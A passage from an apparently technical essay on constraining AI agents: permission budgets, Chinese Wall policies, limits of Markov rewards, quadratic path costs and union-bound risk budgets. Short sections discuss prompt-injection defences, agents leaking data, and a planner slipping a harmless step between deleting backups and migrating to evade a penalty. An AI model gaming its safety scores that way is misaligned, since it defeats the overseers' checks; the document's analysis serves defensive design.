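A single budget works for Meta's rule because the rule only counts properties. It can fail when what matters is which powers go together. Suppose a company gives its agents four office tasks:

- A: add suppliers to the payment list
- B: approve payments to suppliers
- C: submit expense claims
- D: approve expense claims

The company forbids any agent to do both A and B, since the agent could invent a supplier and pay it. It also forbids doing both C and D, since the agent could approve its own claims. It allows A with C, which is ordinary clerical work, and B with D, which is ordinary managerial work.

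Let w be the weight of a task and L the limit. The budget must satisfy four conditions:

w(A) + w(B) > L

w(C) + w(D) > L

w(A) + w(C) ≤ L

w(B) + w(D) ≤ L

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four weights total more than 2L, but adding the last two shows that they total at most 2L. No weights can satisfy both, so every budget either permits a forbidden pair or blocks an allowed one.

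Chvatal and Hammer proved this with the same four inequalities in *Aggregation of Inequalities in Integer Programming* (1975). The result holds whether or not the company allows the remaining pairs, A with D and B with C. They also proved the converse for lists of forbidden pairs, that one budget is enough if no four tasks form this crossed pattern. For example, suppose approving payments conflicts with adding suppliers, entering invoices and changing bank details, but those three don't conflict with one another. A weight of 3 for approval, 1 for each of the others and a limit of 3 enforces the list exactly.

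More generally, one budget works whenever somebody can build the list one task at a time so that each new task conflicts with either all the earlier ones or none of them. Chvatal and Hammer showed that such lists are very rare. By their formula, fewer than one in 18,000 of the possible lists for ten tasks would fit a single budget. Real lists aren't random, and many centre on one sensitive task such as approval, so they are probably much more likely to fit. But a single budget fails if a list contains two unrelated conflicts, and most companies have more than two.

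One fix is to use several budgets and require the agent to stay within all of them. In the example, one budget gives a point each to A and B with a limit of one, and another does the same for C and D. Some longer lists require almost as many budgets as there are tasks. Finding the smallest number of budgets is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large list.

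### Listing what may not go together

Organisations forbade such combinations long before they had AI agents. Under *separation of duties*, no employee has enough authority to commit fraud alone, so one requests an expenditure and another approves it. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) write each such restriction as a set of roles and a number n, where no user is allowed n or more roles from the set. The supplier rule is the set {A, B} with n = 2. Meta's rule has the same form, with its three properties as the set and n = 3.

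In those cases an administrator can decide in advance who gets which role. The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash set out in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* in 1989, leaves more of the choice to the user. It applies to financial analysts who advise competing companies. Their firm groups its files by company and groups competing companies into *conflict of interest classes*. An analyst may open a company's file if they have already opened that company's files, or if they have opened nothing in its class.

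A new analyst can therefore start with any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A's files would be off limits instead. The computer enforces this with a table of which files each analyst has opened. Brewer and Nash use the example of an analyst who falls ill to show why a fixed list of clearances isn't enough. Before a colleague takes over, the firm has to know whether that colleague has already opened a competitor's files.

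With two banks and two oil companies, the policy contains the crossed pattern. It forbids Bank A with Bank B and Oil Company A with Oil Company B, but it allows Bank A with Oil Company A and Bank B with Oil Company B. No single budget can enforce this, but separate budgets for banks and oil companies can, if each company opened adds one point and each budget has a limit of one. As with Meta's properties, each company counts only once, however many of its files are opened.

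### Combinations nobody listed

A list of forbidden combinations allows every combination that isn't on it. A set of 100 tools, the number in RACG's test, has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many for anyone to review by hand. Listing only pairs would miss the danger that Meta had in mind, because forbidding any pair of Meta's properties blocks an agent that the rule permits, and forbidding none lets an agent hold all three.

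Meta avoids most of this work by sorting every tool under three properties, but the rule still allows harms that fit none of its attack patterns. In the database example, the agent that deletes the backups and then runs the migration needs two of the properties, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change them. It has read no untrusted input, so it stays within the Rule of Two and can still lose the company $500,000.

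Data can leak in the same way without an attacker. In an example from the preprint *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug a local application and email a report to a teammate, and the agent sends the teammate sensitive data. The preprint proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any later call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination. This restricts the agent less than removing email altogether, but it is difficult to apply to a language model because the model paraphrases. Software that marks everything the agent writes after reading a secret also blocks harmless reports, while software that looks only for exact copies misses paraphrases.

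### Useful work that the rules block

The Chinese Wall increases the number of staff a firm needs. A firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts to cover them. If all five also choose to open the files of Oil Company A, none of them can open those of Oil Company B, and the firm needs a sixth analyst.

Writing is even more restricted. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. The first could copy Oil Company A's secrets into Bank A's files, where the second could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid users to write to one company's files if they can read another company's, unless the other company's information has been disguised so that nobody can identify the company. An analyst who has opened files on both Bank A and Oil Company A cannot write to either. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*,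 Kessler (1992) called the original write permission very restricted because a user can get it for only one object and only early on. He proposed a modified model that builds more walls as users write.

For AI agents, the need for extra staff is the smaller problem, because a company can start another session at little cost. But agents that share files or notes still need something like the write rule, or one can pass on what another mustn't see. Meta acknowledges a similar drawback in its own rule, because some of the most wanted uses don't fit it well, such as background processes where waiting for human approval would be disruptive. Meta plans to research whether other AI agents could do the supervising.

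A system can also keep all three powers by dividing the work between two agents. In the preprint *Twin Agent* (2026), an Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and sends limited hints to a Safe Agent, which carries out the privileged actions. The Safe Agent never reads the attacker's text directly, but the attacker may still be able to influence the hints. Tighter limits on the hints leave less room for an attack, but they also exclude more information that the Safe Agent may need.

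## Preferences that no step-by-step cost can express

Chvatal and Hammer showed that a single budget can't enforce two crossed conflicts, whatever the weights. Ranking plans by a sum has a similar limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals a designer can convey to an agent by rewarding its individual actions. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *Markov reward* is a number that can depend only on the present state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. A fixed cost per step is a Markov reward with the sign reversed, so their results apply to additive scores too.

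Reinforcement learning usually ranks *policies* rather than plans. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its value is its expected total reward. Most systems multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the value is the expected sum of the undiscounted rewards.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task:

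- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have a higher value than the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

Of the three kinds of task that Abel and colleagues studied, ranking trajectories is the closest to ranking plans by their harm. They found a case of each kind that no Markov reward can express, and one small example covers all three.

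### Two copies on two disks

In the example, an agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose the agent must store two copies of a file, one after the other, each on disk A or disk B. As in the earlier example of a database and its backup, the expected loss is 0.05 if the copies are on different disks, which fail independently, and 5 if they are on the same disk. The designer wants AB or BA, not AA or BB.

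Let r₁(A) and r₁(B) be the rewards for putting the first copy on each disk, and r₂(A) and r₂(B) the rewards for the second. The totals are:

AB: r₁(A) + r₂(B)

BA: r₁(B) + r₂(A)

AA: r₁(A) + r₂(A)

BB: r₁(B) + r₂(B)

The two good plans, AB and BA, together earn all four rewards, and so do the two bad plans, AA and BB. The good plans therefore can't both earn more than both of the bad ones. If AB and BA tie for the highest total, AA and BB must have that total as well. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the second reward by the same factor in all four plans.

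Assigning each copy a cost of 2.5 still gives a valid upper bound, because every plan then scores 5, which is at least its expected loss. But the four plans tie, so the score is useless for choosing between them.

Abel and colleagues give two other examples. In a grid, no Markov reward singles out the four policies that each move in only one direction. A reward also can't distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The second example matters little for harm, since two policies that always take the same actions do the same damage.

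### Testing whether a reward exists

A designer can check whether a task has this problem with Abel and colleagues' algorithm, which either produces a Markov reward for the task or establishes that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding unknown reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A standard linear programming solver can then look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

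Comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would take too long, because ten states with ten actions each already allow ten billion policies. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be turned into the best one through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through one of these neighbours, so if every neighbour is worse than the acceptable policies, every other unacceptable policy is too.

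The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers, but it is NP-hard if they can only be 0 or 1. A scheme with a few fixed penalties, such as RACG's 0, 1 and 4, similarly restricts the values available.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. In their example, the action that keeps the agent where it is in one environment moves it in the other. Similarly, step costs that suit one of a company's systems could be unsuitable when copied to another.

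To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher under a looser standard, where acceptable policies have to beat the unacceptable ones but needn't tie with each other. Designers don't choose goals at random, so these shares are a poor guide to how often the problem comes up in practice.

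In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues chose two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire, and used their algorithm to design a reward for them. The agent quickly learned one of them from this reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

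### Charging each step for the harm it adds

There is a way to make any harm add up. Let H be the expected harm of a history if the agent stops there, with H = 0 before the first step. Charge each step for the change it makes:

charge for step i = H(a₁, …, aᵢ) − H(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Each intermediate value of H is added once and subtracted once, so the charges sum to H of the whole plan. In the migration example, the charge is 0.1 for deleting the backups and 10.1 − 0.1 = 10 for the migration that follows, so the later step's charge includes all the harm from their interaction.

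Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use the same identity for rewards in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They point out that it generally requires a complete memory of the history, which an agent with limited memory may not have.

So whether harm is additive depends on what the state records. Two histories can share a state if every way of continuing adds the same harm to both. The histories "delete" and "rent" can't share one, but adding a single bit to the state, "backups exist", is enough to separate them. In the disk example, the state has to record where the first copy went.

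Some step costs may be negative. Suppose the agent starts with no file to lose. Storing the first copy costs 5, because a failed disk would then destroy the only copy. Storing the second copy on the same disk costs nothing, while storing it on the other disk lowers the total from 5 to 0.05, a cost of −4.95. Uniform-cost search can return the wrong plan when costs are negative, because it stops at the first finished route it takes off the queue, and a route with a higher cost so far might still have a large reduction ahead. A planner with a fixed number of steps can avoid this by finding the best route to every state after one step, then after two, and so on.

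The bigger difficulty is the number of states. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion complete histories. If each had its own state, no two routes would lead to the same state. The planner could then never discard a route because another had reached the same state at lower total risk, and it would have to add up the risk for all ten billion.

Recording only a few facts requires far fewer states, but the number still grows fast. Each yes-or-no fact can double it, so k facts can multiply it by up to 2ᵏ. That is 1,024 for ten facts, about a million for twenty, and more than ten billion for 34. A designer therefore can't record everything that might matter, and has to know which facts do.

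An omission from the state is hard to detect from the scores alone. If the state leaves out the backups, the planner still returns a plan and a total that look just as they would if the state were complete. To discover the omission, someone has to compare migrating after deleting the backups with migrating after renting space. That means estimating the harm of whole sequences, which the additive score was supposed to make unnecessary.

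### What the reward hypothesis requires

Bowling and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what preferences must be like for rewards to add up. Their starting point is the *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, such as a coin toss between two plans. The first four conditions are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

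- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign each history a utility so that ranking lotteries by their average utility matches the preferences. The charging method above then turns those utilities into rewards that sum correctly but may depend on the whole history.

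A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. If two histories each have a 50% chance of happening, and one extra step has to go at the start of one of them, then without discounting the axiom requires indifference about which history gets the step.

Expected harm in the migration example violates this requirement. Suppose the extra step is deleting the backups, and the two histories are running a migration and writing a harmless report. The expected harm is 5.05 (half of 10.1) if the deletion comes before the migration, and 0.06 (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.02) if it comes before the report.

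With discounting, the axiom is looser. Putting a step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, but the factor has to be the same for all pairs of histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility u of the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is a Markov reward. The migration fails this version as well. With backups, migrating is 0.02 worse than writing the report, and without them it is 10 worse, so the factor for deletion would have to be 500. Even if factors above 1 were allowed, a factor of 500 would apply to everything that follows the deletion, and a $500 storage bill would count as $250,000.

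Bowling and colleagues use this framework to answer Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues assume that no goal can prefer one to the other. The disk task violates the fifth axiom because the better disk for the second copy is whichever one doesn't hold the first. Moving the first copy to the other disk therefore reverses the preference, while a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink or erase it.

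This explains the counterexample but does not remove it. Wanting two copies on different disks is sensible, and minimising expected loss satisfies the first four axioms. The fifth axiom seems to be more a requirement that the state record enough information than a requirement of rationality. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolved this type of example by constructing a different state.

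Risk budgets cause a different problem, because they can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for agents that maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. In the earlier example from the discussion of penalties and budgets, a risk budget of 4 favours the middling plan (value 13, risk 3) because the bold one (value 30, risk 12) exceeds the budget. Suppose that whichever plan is chosen has only a 30% chance of going ahead, and otherwise nothing happens. The bold plan then has an expected value of 9 and an expected risk of 3.6, and the middling plan has 3.9 and 0.9. Both are within the budget, so the bold plan wins. Recording more of the history wouldn't help, because no assignment of utilities to histories gives both rankings.

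### Several aims, and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that many common ways of handling risk cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. To count as expressing a preference, a reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. A Markov reward always exists if the only aim is to make one particular deterministic policy optimal.

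They first consider agents with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. A single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out four natural rules, apart from trivial cases:

- put safety first and use speed only to break ties
- judge a policy by whichever reward it does worst on
- count how many rewards reach their targets
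- maximise speed among policies that are safe enough

The last rule is a risk budget. A Markov reward can express it in trivial cases, such as when every policy stays within the budget, because the limit then makes no difference.

Their second result concerns risk aversion. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit of gain adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. A new Markov reward therefore cannot have totals equal to any of the standard risk-averse functions of the old totals. The reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much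 the agent has already gained or lost.

The same happens if harm grows faster than money lost. Suppose harm is the square of the total loss. A loss of 10 adds 100 if it comes first, but 30² − 20² = 500 if it follows a loss of 20. The charging method still works, but the state now has to record a running total, which can take many more values than a single bit.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state. The state then identifies the whole history, so a step-by-step cost can express any function of the total. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. The first objection is weaker for a planner that scores complete plans, since it already needs a model of its environment. But with ten possible actions at each of ten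 steps, the tree has ten billion branches.

Skalse and Abate also introduce *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a Markov reward. But if the task really depends on what the agent could do, no single reward works in all environments. Backups similarly make a migration less dangerous because someone could restore from them, even if nobody ever does. A list of "recoverable" states would become wrong if, for example, the cloud provider stopped keeping old copies.

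A designer who only needs to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones can set a limit on each of several reward totals. Miura (2023) does this for Abel and colleagues' two-state example in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. One reward gives 1 each time the agent uses the second action, and the other gives −1. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never uses the action misses the first limit with a total of 0, and one that always uses it misses the second with a total of −10. The two acceptable policies meet both limits. In the disk example, the equivalent limits are at least one copy on B and at most one.

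Miura proves that limits of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The proof uses up to one limit per unacceptable policy. That could be an enormous number, although one limit often excludes several policies. The limits also don't rank the policies that pass.

### Searching when pairs of steps have costs

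Even a designer who knows every dangerous pair of steps may be unable to find the best plan. Let c(e) be the cost of a step alone and q(e, f) the extra cost when steps e and f are both in the plan:

cost of plan = sum of c(e) over its steps + sum of q(e, f) over its pairs of steps

Finding the route with the lowest cost of this kind is the *quadratic shortest path problem*, which is NP-hard. *Special cases of the quadratic shortest path problem* (Hu and Sotirov, 2016) shows this using the problem of placing n facilities at n sites. Goods flow between each pair of facilities, and the aim is to keep flow times distance low. The paper turns the sites into n stages in a row, each with n parallel edges, one for each facility. A route picks one edge per stage and so assigns a facility to each site. The pair costs represent flow times distance, with a prohibitive cost for invalid assignments.

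This network has the same shape as a plan with n steps and n possible actions at each, so the problem is hard even when every plan has the same length and no plan can return to an earlier point.

The quadratic shortest path problem is also hard in practice. Çela, Klinz and colleagues (2023), in *A linear time algorithm for linearizing quadratic and higher-order shortest path problems*, cite earlier tests in which a leading general solver could handle up to 365 edges and a specialised program up to 1,300 within an hour. *On Solving the Quadratic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) mentions another exact method that solved a 15-by-15 grid (420 edges) within an hour and a half. Faster computers would raise these limits but not remove them. Ordinary shortest-path programs, by comparison, handle millions of edges in a fraction of a second.

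Normal search works in some special cases, such as when only consecutive steps interact and the network has no loops. The planner can then treat each edge as a point, so that the state records the last step taken and the pair cost becomes an ordinary cost of moving from one point to the next. *Efficient labeling algorithms for adjacent quadratic shortest paths* (2021) connects this case to *reload costs*, which arise when two consecutive edges are of different types, such as when freight moves from rail to road.

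This easy case becomes hard again when there are loops. Hu and Sotirov prove that no efficient method can guarantee a route within any constant factor of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They give an example in which the only valid route goes through points 1, 2 and 5 and costs 2. The search that treats edges as points returns the route 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, which costs almost nothing because the detour separates the two edges that interact. That route is invalid because it visits point 2 twice.

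An agent's plan may usually return to an earlier state, so the detour would often be allowed. This creates a loophole if the scoring rule defines the danger badly. Suppose the rule adds a penalty when a migration comes directly after deleting the backups. A planner could avoid the penalty by adding a step between the two, such as checking the time, and the backups would still be gone.

Hu and Sotirov also identify two easy cases in which any pair of steps can interact. In the first, each step e has a number a(e), the cost of any pair of steps e and f is a(e) + a(f), and all routes have the same number of steps. Every step then contributes its number to the same number of pairs, so the planner can fold the pair costs into the single-step costs. In the second, a route's whole cost is the square of the sum of its steps' non-negative numbers a(e). The route with the smallest sum also has the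 smallest square, so the planner can minimize the sum instead. This second case requires each route's total to be certain, because two plans with uncertain losses can have the same average loss but different average squares, the difficulty Skalse and Abate describe.

Çela and colleagues give a general test for whether an additive score can reproduce the cost of every route exactly. Take two routes P₁ and P₂ from the start to some point, and two routes Q₁ and Q₂ from there to the goal. With f for the cost of a complete route, the test is

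f(P₁Q₁) + f(P₂Q₂) = f(P₁Q₂) + f(P₂Q₁)

In a network without loops, exact additive costs exist if and only if this equation holds for every such set of four routes. The theorem covers any route costs, including those that depend on three or more steps. The disk example violates the equation because one side is 5 + 5 = 10 and the other is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The migration example violates it too. If P₁ is deleting the backups, P₂ is renting space, Q₁ is migrating and Q₂ is stopping, the two sides are 10.1 + 0.5 = 10.6 and 0.1 + 0.52 = 0.62. The difference, 9.98, equals the interaction between deleting and migrating.

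A network can have exponentially many sets of four routes, but the algorithm doesn't need to check them all. For pair costs, its running time grows with the square of the number of edges, about as fast as the length of the list of pair costs. For costs on groups of up to d steps, it grows with the dth power of the number of edges. If the network has loops, deciding whether additive costs exist is coNP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely.

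The test relies on pair costs that someone has already estimated, so it can't reveal an interaction that nobody has thought of. A failed test can still help a designer repair the state, because the four routes meet where the state must record another fact, such as whether the backups exist.

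## Dividing a failure budget among the steps of a plan

A designer who can't list every interaction between steps can still limit the chance that anything in a plan goes wrong. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, however the failures are related. The designer can therefore set a limit on the whole plan's failure probability and give each step a share of it. Researchers developed this method for vehicles, and some now apply it to chains of AI agents.

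### A limit on the chance of any failure

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents a planner for vehicles that can be pushed off course by wind and other disturbances. In one example, a small automated aircraft flies from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing one of these places, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

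Each of these limits is a *chance constraint*, a requirement that a set of conditions all hold with at least a stated probability. With C₁ to C_N for the conditions and Δ for the limit:

Pr(C₁ and C₂ and … and C_N) ≥ 1 − Δ

One condition might be that the aircraft is outside the storm ten minutes into the flight, so a single flight has many such conditions. A limit of zero is usually impossible because a strong gust could always push the aircraft off its path.

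Calculating the probability that all the conditions hold means integrating over every position the vehicle might be in at every moment, and there is no formula for the result. Ono and colleagues avoid this with the union bound. They give each condition its own limit δᵢ on the chance that it fails, with

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

If every condition stays within its own limit, the chance that any of them fails is at most Δ. Each condition is easy to check separately. When errors in position follow a normal distribution, the planned path must stay at least 2.3 standard deviations from the boundary for a limit of 1%, and at least 3.1 for a limit of 0.1%. The planner can treat these distances as fixed safety margins and solve an ordinary optimisation problem.

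### Spending the budget where it helps most

Earlier planners gave every condition the same share of the limit. Ono and colleagues use a racing car to show why this is wasteful. The driver wants the fastest route with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner.

Suppose the wall has ten sections, one of them at the corner. Equal shares of 0.01% require a margin of 3.7 standard deviations everywhere. If the corner gets 0.091% and the other nine sections get 0.001% each, the total is the same, but the margin at the corner shrinks to 3.1 while the others grow to 4.3. The car can cut the corner more closely, and the wider margins on the straights barely hinder it.

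Designers of software agents can pay for checks to reduce the risk of each step. Suppose testing that reduces the chance of a failed migration to δ% costs $900/δ, and proofreading that reduces the chance of a wrong announcement to customers to δ% costs $100/δ. The two chances can add up to at most 4%. With equal shares of 2%, the checks cost $450 + $50 = $500. With 3% for the migration and 1% for the announcement, they cost $300 + $100 = $400.

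Ono and colleagues tested their planner in simulations of the personal aircraft and of an uncrewed cargo spacecraft making a rendezvous. They report that dividing the risk this way lost much less performance than earlier approximations. The planner also reserves part of the budget for the chance that a correction exceeds what the vehicle's controls can deliver. It assumes that disturbances don't depend on what the vehicle is doing. That is reasonable for wind, but an AI agent's earlier steps often change what can go wrong later.

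### Ten steps at 1%

How much the union bound overstates the risk depends on how the failures are related. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of failing:

| Relation between failures | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 10% | 0.1 |
| Independent | 9.56% | 0.1 |
| Always happen together | 1% | 0.1 |

The sum of the probabilities is 10% in every case, because it equals the expected number of failures, which doesn't depend on how the failures are related. As an estimate of the chance of at least one failure, it is correct if no two failures can happen together and ten times too high if all of them always happen together. Ono and colleagues expect most vehicle problems to be near the top of the table, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle can't usually hit another at the same moment. Agents whose steps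 all rely on one password or one price list may be closer to the bottom.

The preprint *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that 9.56% is still an upper bound when step failures aren't independent, provided each step has at most a 1% chance of failing given that all earlier steps succeeded. A designer can measure that chance by testing each step only on runs where every earlier step succeeded.

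Ranking plans by summed risk can put them in the wrong order, even though the sum is a valid upper bound on each plan's chance of failure. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, and the failures always coincide. The sum is 10%, but the plan's real chance of failure is 1%. A second plan with two independent steps at 2% each has a sum of 4% and a real chance of failure of 3.96%. A planner that minimises the sum would choose the second plan, although it is nearly four times as likely to fail.

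Long plans also make each step's budget hard to verify. If a 100-step plan has a failure budget of 1%, an equal split allows each step only a 0.01% chance of failure. Confirming a rate that low at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test runs of each step without a single failure.

### Probabilities from the wrong plan

The union bound holds even when failures are not independent. But like a sum of expected losses, it requires each step's risk to be estimated as the step occurs in the plan, rather than in isolation.

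In the database example, neither deleting the backups nor migrating can permanently lose the customer data on its own, so adding their separately assessed risks gives zero. In the plan that deletes the backups first, the migration has a 2% chance of permanently losing the data, and the union bound correctly gives 2% when it uses that figure.

The bound also doesn't cover a harm that isn't among the events whose probabilities the designer adds up. In the earlier example, an agent opens a database to the internet and then removes the password. If a step counts as failed only when its command doesn't run properly, both steps may have a failure probability of zero, even when measured inside the plan, yet anyone can read the data afterward. More accurate measurement won't help, because no event on the list describes the exposure. The designer has to add one, such as "outsiders can read the database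 after this step", which has a probability of 100% at the second step of this plan.

The vehicle planner avoids both mistakes. It calculates the spread of possible positions at each moment from all the earlier controls, so every probability is specific to the plan being evaluated. It also defines events by where the vehicle is, such as inside the storm, so they cover the harm whatever caused it.

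### Replanning without a fresh budget

Many agents make a new plan after every step, which can push the total risk over the budget. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for self-driving vehicles. Suppose the limit is 1% over 100 steps, and the vehicle plans ten steps ahead, so each plan is allowed a proportional share of 0.1%. The vehicle carries out only the first step before replanning with a new allowance of 0.1%. If every plan puts its whole allowance on the first step, the total risk can reach 10%. In general, a planner that looks N steps ahead can exceed the limit by a factor of N.

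Huang and colleagues fix this with a running budget. The vehicle subtracts the risk of each step from the budget, which enforces an *interval risk bound*: the chance of a collision in T steps is at most ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is an extra amount for each step. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. The risk of stopping is counted in advance, so a stop always stays within the budget. An AI agent would need an equally safe way to stop, and halting halfway through a migration might not be safe enough.

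### Choosing a chain of agents

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) divides a risk budget among AI agents that work one after another. It represents the options as a graph without loops, in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a chain of agents that can do the whole task. In one example, a drone can reach a room through either of two other rooms, and a separately trained agent controls it on each leg. In another, one language-model agent fetches literacy statistics from UNESCO or the World Bank, and a second writes a program to plot them.

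Each agent has a loss, such as how close the drone came to an obstacle or how much information the model made up. The loss of a chain is the largest loss of any agent in it, rather than the sum. This suits a measure like distance from obstacles, because several comfortable passes don't add up to a near miss. The aim is to find the chain with the lowest value-at-risk, which here means the lowest level that all the agents' losses stay within with a fixed probability 1 − α. A chance constraint instead fixes the level and limits the probability of exceeding it.

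The union bound again allows the designer to split the budget α. Suppose α is 10%, there are two agents, and their losses exceed the following levels in 2%, 5% and 8% of runs:

| Share of runs | First agent's loss exceeds | Second agent's loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 4 |
| 5% | 6 | 3 |
| 8% | 4 | 2 |

If each agent gets 5%, the levels are 6 and 3, so the chain's loss exceeds 6 in at most 10% of runs. If the first agent gets 8% and the second 2%, both levels are 4, so the chain's loss exceeds 4 in at most 10% of runs. The second split gives a tighter bound for the same chain.

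To find the best chain and the best split together, Shabadi and Alur cut the budget into equal parts and work through the graph from the start. For each point in the graph and each amount of budget used so far, their program stores the path with the lowest level. To extend a path, it tries every preceding point and every way of dividing the budget between the earlier agents and the new one. For each option, it takes the higher of the two resulting levels, because the chain's loss is the maximum of its agents' losses. It then keeps the option with the lowest result. The running time grows with the square of the number of points and roughly with the square of the number of budget parts. Checking every path could take exponentially longer.

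The program estimates each new agent's losses by running it on outputs from the stored path, so the probabilities come from inside the plan, as the union bound requires. But the program keeps only one path for each point and amount of budget, and it may discard a slightly riskier path that would have made the next agent's job safer. Uniform-cost search lost the rental plan in the database example in the same way. The chain the program returns may therefore not be the best one, but its bound would still be valid, apart from sampling error.

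Shabadi and Alur rule this out in their proof of near-optimality by assuming that all the agents' losses are independent and that an agent's losses don't depend on the path taken to reach it. Then, with enough samples and budget parts, the reported level is no higher than the best chain's value-at-risk for a budget of α − α²/2, which is 9.5% when α is 10%.

They argue that independence holds when losses measure aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as safety or privacy, rather than its success at the task. Independence seems doubtful for language models, since two agents built on the same model, or reading the same misleading page, could well go wrong together.

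### How the agent chains performed

Shabadi and Alur tested the method on four simulated tasks: flying a drone, crossing a set of rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and carrying boxes on limited battery power. The agents were controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. On all four tasks, the method chose the same chain as a program that examined every path. Its estimates were also close. In the rooms task with a 10% budget, the loss stayed within the estimated level in 91.2% of 10,000 new runs, against a target of 90%. The eight agents' shares of that budget ranged from 0 to 2.3 percentage points. The graphs were small, with 16 paths for the rooms and two for the robot arm, so the experiments tested accuracy more than the ability to search large graphs.

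The results are much better than the theory guarantees. For the rooms task, with 10,000 samples and 100 budget parts, the proof allows for a sampling error of about 3 percentage points per agent at 95% confidence. The total for eight agents is 24 points, so the proof guarantees only that the loss stays within the estimated level 66% of the time. Reducing that total to one point would take nearly six million samples.

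In another experiment, Shabadi and Alur gave simulated agents correlated losses by combining a random term shared by all agents with a separate one for each. They found the approximation reasonable up to a "correlation level" of 0.5. This level is the weight on the shared term, and the correlation between any two agents' losses is its square, 0.25. The test therefore supports the method only for fairly weak correlation.

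When all the losses were identical, the approximation failed by overestimating the risk. Ten identical agents with a 10% budget would get 1% each, so the program would report the loss that the chain exceeds in 1% of runs instead of 10%. If losses are normally distributed, that loss is 2.3 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.3. This can affect the ranking, because a chain of closely linked agents will look worse than it is compared with a chain of independent ones.

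### Any failure and every failure

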